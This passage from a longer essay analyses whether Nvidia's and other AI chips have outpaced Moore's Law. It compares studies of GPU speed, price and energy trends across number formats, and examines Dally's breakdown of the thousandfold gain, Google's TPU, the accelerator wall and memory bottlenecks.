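| Original wording | 25-fold in 5 years | 1.1 years | 625-fold |
| Computex, 2024 | 1,000-fold in 8 years | 0.8 years | 5,600-fold |
| Interview, January 2025 | 1,000-fold in 10 years | 1.0 years | 1,000-fold |
| Moore's Law, for comparison | 2-fold in 2 years | 2.0 years | 32-fold |

The Computex version compares different kinds of arithmetic. The P100 of 2016 ran at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, while the B200 of 2024 is listed at 20,000 trillion in FP4. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip work when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. In dense FP16, meaning 16-bit arithmetic with nothing skipped, the B200 reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so the gain is 118-fold instead of a thousandfold. That is still a doubling every 1.2 years, but the period begins just before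 Nvidia introduced tensor cores.

In the 2025 interview, Huang made his claim about whole systems. "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," he said, explaining that Nvidia can develop the chip, the system, the software libraries and the algorithms together. The company said that its latest superchip, a module that combines GPUs with a CPU, ran trained AI models more than 30 times as fast as the previous generation. Dense FP16 speed per GPU rose only 2.3-fold between the H100 and the B200, so most of the 30-fold gain must have come from other changes, such as shorter number formats, more GPUs working together and better software. Huang could be right about systems even if chips alone improved much more slowly.

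### One-time gains and faster rates

Chips can get ahead of Moore's Law by improving at a faster rate or by making a single jump in performance. The two are easy to confuse because a jump shortens the average doubling time of any period that contains it.

Suppose chip speed normally doubles every 2.3 years, and that once in a period of T years engineers also find a way to make chips ten times as fast. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so speed doubles T/2.3 + 3.3 times over the period.

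| Length of period | Doublings without the jump | Doublings with the jump | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 | 5.5 | 0.9 years |
| 10 years | 4.3 | 7.7 | 1.3 years |
| 18 years | 7.8 | 11.1 | 1.6 years |
| 40 years | 17.4 | 20.7 | 1.9 years |

The underlying rate is the same in every row. Measured over the five years around the jump, growth looks close to Huang's law, but over forty years it looks close to Moore's Law. A forecaster who extends the five-year trend is assuming that engineers will find another tenfold gain every five years.

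CSET describes a jump of this kind when it claims that a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of Moore's Law improvements. The claim compares two types of chip at one moment, as do the speed-ups measured by Raina and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, so it doesn't give a rate of improvement.

A thousandfold advantage is also the top of the range in CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, which estimates that AI-specialised designs are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary chips for training. CSET's comparison implies that CPU speed doubles every 2.6 years, and at that rate a tenfold advantage equals less than nine years of CPU improvement. The number of years also depends on how fast CPUs improve. If CPU speed took four years to double, the same thousandfold advantage would equal 40 years of improvement, although the AI chip would be no better.

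### Epoch AI's studies of FP32 speed

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combined two datasets to get the speeds and prices of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It measured speed in FP32 and also fitted trends to smaller groups of chips.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of speed | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
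| Commonly used in machine learning | 26 | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Best in each month | 57 | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| With FP16 figures, measured in FP16 | 91 | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |

The machine-learning chips appear to have kept pace with Moore's Law. Epoch AI suspects that part of their improvement came from researchers' buying habits, since the older chips in this group were mid-range models and the newer ones were among the best available. If laboratories spend more on each chip over time, the chips they use improve faster than chips in general. The group is also small. The 95% range for the doubling time of its speed per dollar runs from 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the data cannot show whether these chips improved faster or slower than Moore's Law.

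Epoch AI concluded that Huang's law greatly overstates the trend. This is true of FP32, but Huang's claim is about AI tasks, for which FP32 had become a poor measure by the late 2010s. The FP16 data were a better test but covered few chips. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal, of AI Impacts, which found that speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for FP32, every three years for FP16 and every 1.8 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds, the combined operation that tensor cores perform. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year figure because it was based on nine data points, but the ordering of the three figures was a good guide to later findings.

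Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined the effect of number format directly, using data on 47 GPUs and other AI chips released between 2010 and 2023 that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. It grew slightly more slowly than the ideal version of Moore's Law but faster than the actual number of transistors on the same chips, which doubled every 2.9 years.

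Epoch AI then compared each chip's speed in shorter number formats with its own FP32 speed. On average, tensor cores were about eight times as fast in FP16 and about 13 times as fast in INT8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. For the H100, the ratios were 15 and 30. Epoch AI put the gain from FP16 and tensor cores at roughly tenfold, which would take 7.6 years at the usual rate of FP32 improvement.

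The tenfold figure is a rough average. Epoch AI had tensor-core FP16 speeds for only eight chips, too few to estimate a trend, so its 2023 study established a jump but not how fast tensor cores themselves were improving.

### MIT FutureTech's 102 chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The team included Kenneth Flamm, who measured the slowdown in Intel's processors. They fitted an exponential trend to the chips' theoretical peak speeds, using the tensor-core speed for chips that had one.

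| Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP64, chips with many FP64 units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | 20% | 3.79 years |

Counting sparsity shortens the FP16 doubling time to 1.27 years, but a program benefits only if its data have enough zeros in the right pattern. Without sparsity, the doubling time for the best chip of each year is 1.32 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this growth is slightly slower than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, measured in a similar way, so chip speeds had outpaced transistor counts before.

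Nvidia's top chip got much slower between 2022 and 2025 at 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which climate models and other scientific simulations often need. Nvidia has increasingly used the space on its chips for other things. FP64 speed peaked at 67 trillion FLOP/s with the H100 in 2022. The B300 of 2025 has so few FP64 units that Del Sozzo and colleagues moved it to the group with the 20% growth rate, where every chip is below 2 trillion. The 40% trend therefore leaves out the largest decline.

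### Why one study finds 1.7 years and another 2.3

Epoch AI found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it doubled every 1.67 years. Part of the difference comes from which chips they included. Epoch AI combined data-centre GPUs with gaming cards and chips from Google and AMD. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because most companies that use AI rely on them, and because they think a mixed sample gives too much weight to chips that few people use.

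The treatment of tensor cores matters more. Since 2020 Nvidia's tensor cores have accepted a format called TF32, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as FP32 although it has only 19 bits. The B300 runs at about 75 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary FP32 and 1,125 trillion in TF32. The first chip in the series, the C870 of 2007, ran at 0.35 trillion in FP32. From the C870 to the B300, speed doubled every 1.5 years if TF32 counts as FP32 and every 2.3 years if it does not. The 2.3-year doubling time matches the one in Epoch AI's study.

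The FP16 trend has a similar change partway through. Before 2016, Nvidia's data-centre chips could handle 16-bit numbers only through software, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used each earlier chip's FP32 speed as its FP16 speed. This is reasonable for estimating how fast a chip could train a neural network, since a researcher in 2012 had to use 32-bit arithmetic even when 16 bits would have been enough. But the trend then starts with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and ends with 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, so the growth rate includes the jump between them. In the earlier example, adding one tenfold jump to a doubling every 2.3 years gave an apparent doubling time of 1.6 years over 18 years. That reduction of 0.7 years is most of the difference between Epoch AI's 2.3 years and the 1.43 years for FP16.

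Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for combining formats from FP16 down to FP4, which they estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Their own trends combine 32-bit with 16-bit numbers and 32-bit with 19-bit ones. They say they are describing how people had to use the early chips, and that they do not assume formats will keep getting shorter. This is a fair defence of their trends as history, but using them to forecast would raise a weaker form of the same problem.

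However, they have a good argument for counting tensor cores. Tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units share the space on a chip, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other. Ordinary FP32 speed grew about sevenfold between the P100 in 2016 and the B300 in 2025, while Moore's Law would have produced a 23-fold increase. A trend based only on ordinary FP32 therefore understates what Nvidia's engineers achieved, because they put their effort into tensor cores.

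### Seven Nvidia chips, 2007 to 2026

The table below follows one company's data-centre chips, using published specifications. Each figure is a multiple of the C870's, which had 1.4 million transistors per mm² and ran at 0.35 trillion FLOP/s. The last column shows what a doubling every two years since 2007 would have produced.

| Chip | Year | Density | Ordinary FP32 speed | Fastest dense FP16 speed | Moore's Law |
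|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2050 | 2010 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P100 | 2016 | 18 | 31 | 61 | 23 |
| V100S | 2019 | 18 | 47 | 376 | 64 |
| H100 | 2022 | 70 | 194 | 2,860 | 181 |
| B300 | 2025 | About 92 | 217 | 6,510 | 512 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Not published | 376 | 11,600 | 724 |

The B300's density is based on an assumed area of about 800 mm² for each of its two pieces of silicon, or dies. Rubin's speeds are Nvidia's preliminary figures. As in the MIT study, the FP16 column uses FP32 speeds for the C870 and the C2050, which had no FP16 hardware.

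From 2007 to 2022, ordinary FP32 speed rose 194-fold, close to the 181-fold increase expected under Moore's Law, even though transistor density rose only 70-fold. FP32 speed then fell behind Moore's Law. FP16 speed moved ahead of it between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed far ahead since.

| Period | Doubling time of density | Doubling time of FP32 speed | Doubling time of FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
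| 2007–2022 | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 2010–2019 | 4.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2022–2026 | About 7 years (to 2025) | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

In the row for 2010 to 2019, FP32 speed grew 16-fold, while Moore's Law would have given 23-fold. FP16 speed grew 126-fold. The entire difference between FP16 and FP32 growth comes from the V100S's tensor cores, which make it eight times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP32.

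The density figure for this period is misleadingly low because the comparison ends with the V100S, a slightly faster version of a 2017 chip. The much denser A100 arrived a few months later, in May 2020. Ending with the A100 instead raises the growth in density since 2010 from less than fivefold to almost twelvefold. It has little effect on the result for FP32 performance, which grew 19-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold under Moore's Law.

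After the jump, FP16 growth was much closer to Moore's Law. The V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores, reached 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Rubin reaches about 4,000 trillion. Both figures are for dense FP16 on tensor cores. The gain is 32-fold in nine years, or a doubling every 1.8 years. The V100 had one large die, while Rubin computes on two, so the gain per die is only 16-fold, or a doubling every 2.25 years.

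Adjusting for the amount of silicon matters even more for the latest chips. Dense FP16 speed quadrupled in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, which exactly matches the Moore's Law pace of doubling every two years, but one of those two doublings came from using twice as many large dies.

Nvidia's headline figures have kept growing faster because they moved to shorter formats. The H100 reached about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, its shortest floating-point format. Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion in FP4 when training a network, which is nearly 18 times as much and amounts to doubling about once a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends, reasoning that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so readers could work out the figures for shorter formats from FP16. But they note that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin's FP4 training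 speed is nearly nine times its FP16 speed instead of four. FP16 trends may therefore be starting to understate progress in AI arithmetic, much as FP32 trends did after 2017.

Other companies' chips have improved even faster from a lower starting point. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's in 2017, when only Nvidia had tensor cores. By 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia's speed grew 18-fold in those eight years, so AMD's must have grown about 100-fold, doubling every 1.2 years. Much of AMD's growth came from adding its own matrix units in 2020, the same jump Nvidia had already made with tensor cores.

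### Speed per dollar

A buyer can get more speed by paying for more silicon, so a stricter test takes price into account. Launch prices in the MIT study rose 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years. The price of each year's best chip rose 22.7% a year, doubling every 3.4 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year across all the chips for which they had prices, practically the same as the Moore's Law rate of 41.4%. That growth includes the one-time gain from FP16 and tensor cores. Among the yearly leaders, FP16 speed ranged from 0.35 trillion to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of about 6,500, but speed per dollar ranged over a factor of only about 216 because prices also rose.

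These prices are uncertain. Nvidia usually does not publish a retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. They also did not adjust for inflation. American consumer prices rose about 55% between 2007 and 2025, so adjusting for it would shorten the doubling time from 2.0 years to about 1.9.

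The disagreement over FP32 almost disappears once price comes in. All of the following estimates are close to 30% a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years:

| Study | Chips | Growth in FP32 speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 33% a year |
| Epoch AI, later data cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues | About 170 AI chips | 30% a year |
| Baily and colleagues, cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues | GPUs of all kinds | 32% a year |
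| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 31% a year |

Baily and colleagues reported that the price of a given speed fell 24% a year, which means speed per dollar rose 32% a year. This agrees with the MIT figure partly by coincidence, because only the MIT figure counts TF32 on tensor cores. The prices of the faster data-centre chips also rose more quickly, which offset much of their advantage.

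Speed per dollar has probably grown more slowly since 2017. Dense FP16 speed rose 18-fold between the V100 and the B300. If the price of top chips kept rising at its long-run rate of 22.7% a year, it rose about fivefold over the same eight years, and speed per dollar grew about 3.5-fold, doubling every 4.4 years. This estimate is rough because it applies an 18-year price trend to an eight-year period, but it suggests that the match with Moore's Law depends on including the jump.

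Launch prices also don't show how the price of using a chip changes after its release. Many AI developers rent computing by the hour. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier because demand had grown faster than efficiency. Developers would normally expect the rent on an old chip to fall as better ones appear. Instead, those who kept renting H100s got less computing per dollar, even while the chips on sale were improving.

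### Speed per watt

Electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run, so speed per watt matters for large AI systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that among each year's best chips, FP16 speed per watt grew 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Speed itself grew only slightly faster, because power use rose slowly, from 171 watts for the C870 to about 1,100 for the B300.

Gains in energy efficiency also depend on the number format. Epoch AI found that FP32 speed per watt doubled only every three years on machine-learning chips. The FP16 rate is also much lower if the jump to tensor cores is excluded. The V100 used 300 watts and delivered 0.42 trillion FLOP/s per watt in dense FP16, while the B300 delivers about 2 trillion. That is nearly a fivefold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 3.5 years.

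Data from complete machines also show slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years, while their power needs doubled every year. The largest machines therefore gained more computing from using more electricity than from using it more efficiently.

All these figures rely on theoretical peak speeds and on a chip's thermal design power, the amount of heat its cooling system must remove. Peak speeds assume a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly, and actual power use can exceed the design figure. Epoch AI estimates that AI training typically achieves 20% to 70% of peak speed. These errors affect trends less than figures for individual chips, unless the share of peak speed that programs reach has changed over time.

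### The answer for each measure

In the final table, a doubling time between 1.7 and 2.3 years counts as about equal to Moore's Law. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, the number of transistors on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.9 years. Most of these measures would count as faster if they were compared with that pace instead.

| Measure | Doubling time | Basis | Faster than Moore's Law? |
|---|---|---|---|
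| Nvidia's headline AI speed, FP16 to sparse FP4, 2016–2024 | 0.8 years | Huang's Computex claim | Yes, but the format changed |
| FP16 speed, 2007–2025 | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Yes |
| FP16 speed per watt, best chip of each year | 1.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Yes |
| FP32 speed, counting 19-bit TF32 | 1.67 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Yes, narrowly |
| FP16 speed on tensor cores, 2017–2026 | 1.8 years | V100 and Rubin | About equal |
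| FP16 speed per dollar | 2.0 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | About equal |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 units | 2.1 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | About equal |
| Ordinary FP32 speed, 2010–2023 | 2.3 years | Epoch AI | About equal |
| Transistor density, 2007–2022 | 2.4 years | C870 and H100 | No |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 2.5 years | Epoch AI | No |
| FP32 speed per watt | 3.0 years | Epoch AI | No |
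| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 units | 3.8 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues | No |

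## Where did the extra speed come from, and can it continue?

AI chips got ahead of Moore's Law mainly through shorter number formats and circuits that do many multiplications with one instruction. Engineers can't repeat either gain many more times, because formats are already down to 4 bits and instructions already add little overhead to the arithmetic. Further growth depends more on transistors, power and memory.

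### Dally's thousandfold breakdown

In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told an engineering conference where the company's thousandfold gain in single-GPU inference speed over ten years had come from. Inference means running a neural network after its training is finished. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, lists Dally's four factors.

| Source | Gain | Doublings |
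|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16-fold | 4.0 |
| Richer instructions | 12.5-fold | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing, 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000-fold | 10 |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* attributes the 12.5-fold gain to the H100's Transformer Engine, which switches between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but Merritt classifies the engine under number formats.

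The total matches Nvidia's published figures for the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022.

| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11 |
| Area | 561 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.5 |
| Clock speed | 0.73 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 2.5 |
| Power | 235 watts | 700 watts | 3.0 |
| Top speed (trillion operations per second) | 3.9 in FP32 | 3,960 in 8-bit, with sparsity | 1,000 |

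The factor of 2.5 for manufacturing looks too low. It equals the rise in clock speed, but the H100 also has 11 times as many transistors, which Nvidia could fit in only because manufacturers had made transistors smaller. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article made much the same objection. The number of transistors multiplied by clock speed rose 28-fold, which accounts for nearly five of the ten doublings and leaves a 36-fold gain for design.

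Dally may have been thinking of energy instead. If a chip is already as hot as its cooling allows, extra transistors help only when each operation takes less energy, so energy per operation is a reasonable measure of what manufacturing contributed.

### Why halving the bits more than halves a multiplier

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much as people do long multiplication. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, so numbers with twice as many digits need four times as many of these small products. With floating-point numbers, the circuit multiplies only the fractions, which hold the digits, and adds the exponents.

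| Format | Digits in the fraction | Single-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| FP8, more precise version | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

Going from FP32 to FP16 halves the bits but cuts the number of products almost fivefold. According to a press report that StatNano (2023) reprinted, Dally used a simpler rule, that the energy for a multiplication is proportional to the square of the number of bits. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the energy by a factor of 16, the same factor he credited to number formats.

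Whole-number arithmetic uses even less energy and chip area. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's paper on its first TPU, reports that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying FP16 numbers. Adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area, because a floating-point adder first has to line up the two exponents.

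Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's peak speed, which is less than its multipliers gain. Wires and buffers shrink only in proportion to the bits, and running totals need more bits than the inputs. Google's TPU, for example, multiplied 8-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits. If each halving doubles peak speed, going from 32 bits to 8 would make a chip four times as fast, so Dally's factor of 16 probably describes multipliers better than whole chips.

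### How tensor cores save on instructions

A processor has to fetch and decode an instruction before it can multiply two numbers. Dally gave an example in which the arithmetic used 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and this overhead used 30 picojoules, 20 times as much.

The first tensor cores multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-adds, so the whole operation does 64. With Dally's figures, the energy use is:

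1. 64 × (1.5 + 30), or 2,016 picojoules, if each multiply-add has its own instruction.
2. 64 × 1.5 + 30, or 126 picojoules, if one instruction covers all 64.

The second method uses a sixteenth of the energy for the same arithmetic. This is a simplification, because the overhead of a real instruction rises somewhat with the amount of data. For a later instruction that multiplies matrices of whole numbers, Dally put the overhead at 16% of the energy for the arithmetic. Eliminating that remaining overhead would save only about 14% of the total, so Nvidia has already achieved most of this gain.

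### What 2:4 sparsity skips

Many of the weights in a trained network, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are zero or close to it, and multiplying by them wastes time and energy. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

Suppose four weights are 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the inputs are a, b, c and d. The chip stores only 0.8, −0.5 and their positions. It uses the positions to select a and d, then computes 0.8a − 0.5d with two multiplications instead of four. The fixed pattern keeps the multipliers equally busy. If zeros could fall anywhere, some multipliers would finish early and wait for the others.

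Few networks have this pattern naturally, so developers usually create it by setting the smallest weights to zero and training the network further. Dally said that some networks lose no accuracy when developers remove half or more of their neurons, but this is not true of every network. Sparsity also helps less on some newer hardware, such as the B300, where it adds only about a third to the rated speed in FP4.

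### Google's first TPU

Google's TPU shows how much design can achieve without better transistors. In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double the capacity of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers designed a chip for inference and had it running in the data centres within 15 months.

The chip's main component is a grid of 256 × 256 units, each of which does one 8-bit multiply-add per clock cycle. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, the peak at 700 million cycles a second is 65,536 × 2 × 0.7 billion, or about 92 trillion operations a second. Each input passes from one unit to the next across the grid, so the chip can read it from its buffer once and use it 256 times. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip, which has no caches and about a dozen instructions.

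Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and with one of the two GPU dies on Nvidia's K80 card. They used six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference.

| Measure | TPU's advantage over the CPU | TPU's advantage over the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, geometric mean | 14.5-fold | 13.2-fold |
| Speed, weighted by how much Google used each program | 29.2-fold | 15.3-fold |
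| Speed per watt, whole server | 17- to 34-fold | 14- to 16-fold |
| Speed per watt, without the host CPU | 41- to 83-fold | 25- to 29-fold |

The TPU's peak speed was 33 times the GPU's, at half the rated power. Both were 28 nm chips, so smaller transistors cannot explain the difference.

Some conditions favoured the TPU. It used 8-bit numbers, while the GPU used floating-point arithmetic. Google also turned off the GPU's faster clock setting to limit heat. The most important condition was a 7-millisecond time limit on one program. To meet it, the GPU could process only 16 requests at once and reached 37% of its best throughput, while the TPU processed 200 at once and reached 80%. Google's users did need quick answers, but the GPU would have done better on work without a deadline.

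GPU designers later adopted the same methods. According to Merritt, Dally claimed by 2023 that matrix instructions could make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while keeping them programmable. If he is right, Nvidia has already achieved most of the savings that Google demonstrated and can't get them again by specialising further.

### Which gains can engineers repeat?

Nvidia has halved the length of its number formats three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can do so only twice more before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles peak speed, those two would give a fourfold gain, equal to two years of growth at the rate of Huang's law. In practice, FP4 numbers use more than 4 bits each, because Nvidia's version adds an 8-bit scale factor to every group of 16. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that shorter formats reduce accuracy and that converting numbers to them takes extra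 work.

Dally thinks there is still room for improvement. Ordinary floating-point formats are about equally precise for large and small numbers, but a network's weights cluster around zero. A format with more of its values near zero could therefore keep a network accurate with fewer bits. He also wants chips to skip more weights and to skip zeros among the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. Skipping three of every four weights would double peak speed again, but only for networks that still work with only a quarter of their weights.

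Bigger chips, paired dies, higher power and higher prices add inputs instead of making better use of them. The H100 used three times as much power as the K20X, so the thousandfold gain in speed was only about a 335-fold gain in speed per watt. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in dense FP16, but it has about twice as much silicon, made with the same family of processes, so its speed per mm² is only about 15% higher.

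Nvidia's older K80 also had two dies, but a slow link connected them. The link between the two dies in recent chips is fast enough for programs to treat them as one GPU. Manufacturers can keep adding dies, but the buyer has to pay for, power and cool each one.

### The accelerator wall

In *The accelerator wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue that specialised chips will stop improving much once transistors do, because there are only so many good ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and engineers eventually find most of them.

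One study separated design from manufacturing by dividing each chip's gain in performance by the gain expected from its transistors alone. It estimated the expected gain with a model based on the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. If a chip is 12 times as fast as an older one and better transistors explain a factor of 8, the remaining factor of 1.5 is its "specialisation return".

Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per mm² in about four years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a specialisation return of only 1.7. GPUs drew game scenes 13 to 16 times as fast as earlier models, with a return between 1.0 and 1.6. Neural networks run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged, had higher returns of up to 6 because researchers were still finding better ways to organise the arithmetic.

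In Bitcoin mining, specialisation return jumped most when miners switched to a new kind of chip, such as from FPGAs to ASICs built only for mining. After each switch, most of the improvement came from transistors. In a blog post for Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe optimisation gains as "non-recurring".

Fuchs and Wentzlaff forecast how much further each kind of chip could improve if 5 nm were the last manufacturing process. Graphics performance would rise 1.4- to 2.5-fold, and neural networks on FPGAs would run 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast. But 5 nm was not the last process, since 3 nm and 2 nm followed. The forecast also assumed that graphics chips would stay within 345 watts and 1.5 GHz. Those limits were too strict, because the RTX 5090, made on a process from the 5 nm family, uses 575 watts and runs at up to 2.4 GHz.

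They made no forecast for neural networks on GPUs, but we can apply a rough version of their method to Nvidia's chips by multiplying transistor count by clock speed. All the speeds below exclude sparsity. The Rubin rows use Nvidia's preliminary speeds and leave out clock speed, counting only Rubin's 336 billion transistors.

| Chips | Format | Gain in speed | Gain from transistors and clock speed | Specialisation return |
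|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to V100, 2012–2017 | FP32, then FP16 | 32-fold | 6.2-fold | 5.1 |
| V100 to H100, 2017–2022 | FP16 | 7.9-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.7 |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | FP16 | 4.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.0 |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | FP8 | 8.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.1 |

The FP16 figures fit the theory well. Nvidia got a large gain from introducing tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, a small one over the next five years and none after that. The FP8 figure fits less well, because FP8 speed per transistor doubled after 2022. Nvidia probably did this by devoting more of each chip to short formats, which it can't do indefinitely.

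### Peak speed and the memory bottleneck

Google's TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations a second but averaged only 21.4 trillion on the six programs, mainly because of memory. A chip cannot multiply numbers faster than its memory delivers them. Its speed therefore cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, multiplied by the number of operations the program does with each byte.

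The TPU's memory delivered 34 billion bytes a second. One of Google's programs did 200 multiply-adds, or 400 operations, with each byte of weights. Memory therefore limited it to 13.6 trillion operations a second (34 billion × 400), and its measured speed was 12.3 trillion. Another program, which did 2,888 multiply-adds with each byte, reached 86 trillion.

Jouppi and colleagues estimated that memory with five times the bandwidth would have made the TPU 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast, excluding time spent waiting for the host CPU. A 50% higher clock speed would have made almost no difference. A larger grid would have slowed the chip slightly, because many matrices would not have filled it. For example, a 600 × 600 matrix took nine passes and 18 microseconds on the 256-wide grid, but would have taken four passes and 32 microseconds on a 512-wide grid.

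The same limit applies to chatbots. To produce each piece of text with a simple language model, a chip must read all the model's weights from memory. If it serves one user in FP16, it does two operations with each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip would run at 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak. Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight many times after reading it.

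Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41 years, compared with 1.43 years for FP16 speed. A program therefore had to do 32.5% more operations per byte each year to keep a chip fully busy.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor, raised top bandwidth from 333 billion to 732 billion bytes a second when Nvidia adopted it in 2016. But HBM is expensive, and across all the GPUs with known prices, bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Shorter number formats help here too, because they fit more numbers into the same bytes.

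Rubin's memory bandwidth is an exception to the slow trend. Nvidia lists it at 22 trillion bytes a second, 6.6 times the H100's, which implies a doubling about every year and a half since 2022. Over those four years, bandwidth grew faster than FP16 speed but more slowly than FP8 speed.

### Does Huang's law depend on Moore's Law?

Specialised chips are fast mostly because they do many calculations at once, and every extra multiplier needs more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore conclude that these chips still depend heavily on Moore's Law, even though engineers turned to them because it was slowing. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, by Dally, Turakhia and Han, also attributes most of the speed-up to parallelism, and it attributes most of the efficiency to specialisation.

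Dally nevertheless expects Huang's law to continue. He points to simpler numbers, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication, and says that faster links between GPUs multiply the gains from each chip. Huang similarly argues that Nvidia can improve the chip, the system and the software together.

Better software can make up for some weaknesses in hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, its engineers compensated by changing how the chips divided up the work. But these gains are limited, since a program that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed. Connecting more GPUs makes a system faster mainly by adding silicon.

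Recent chips partly support both sides. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B300 but is 2.5 times as fast at FP4 training, so Nvidia raised speed per transistor by about half in one year. In FP16, speed per transistor rose only about 10%.

Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia kept up with Huang's law by switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Rubin's FP4 speed is nearly 18 times the H100's FP8 speed. A second die contributed a factor of 2, more transistors on each die a factor of 2.1, and shorter numbers and other design changes a factor of 4.2. To repeat that increase by 2030, Nvidia would need similar gains from all three sources, but it would be starting from 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

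## What do these arguments tell us about the pace of AI?

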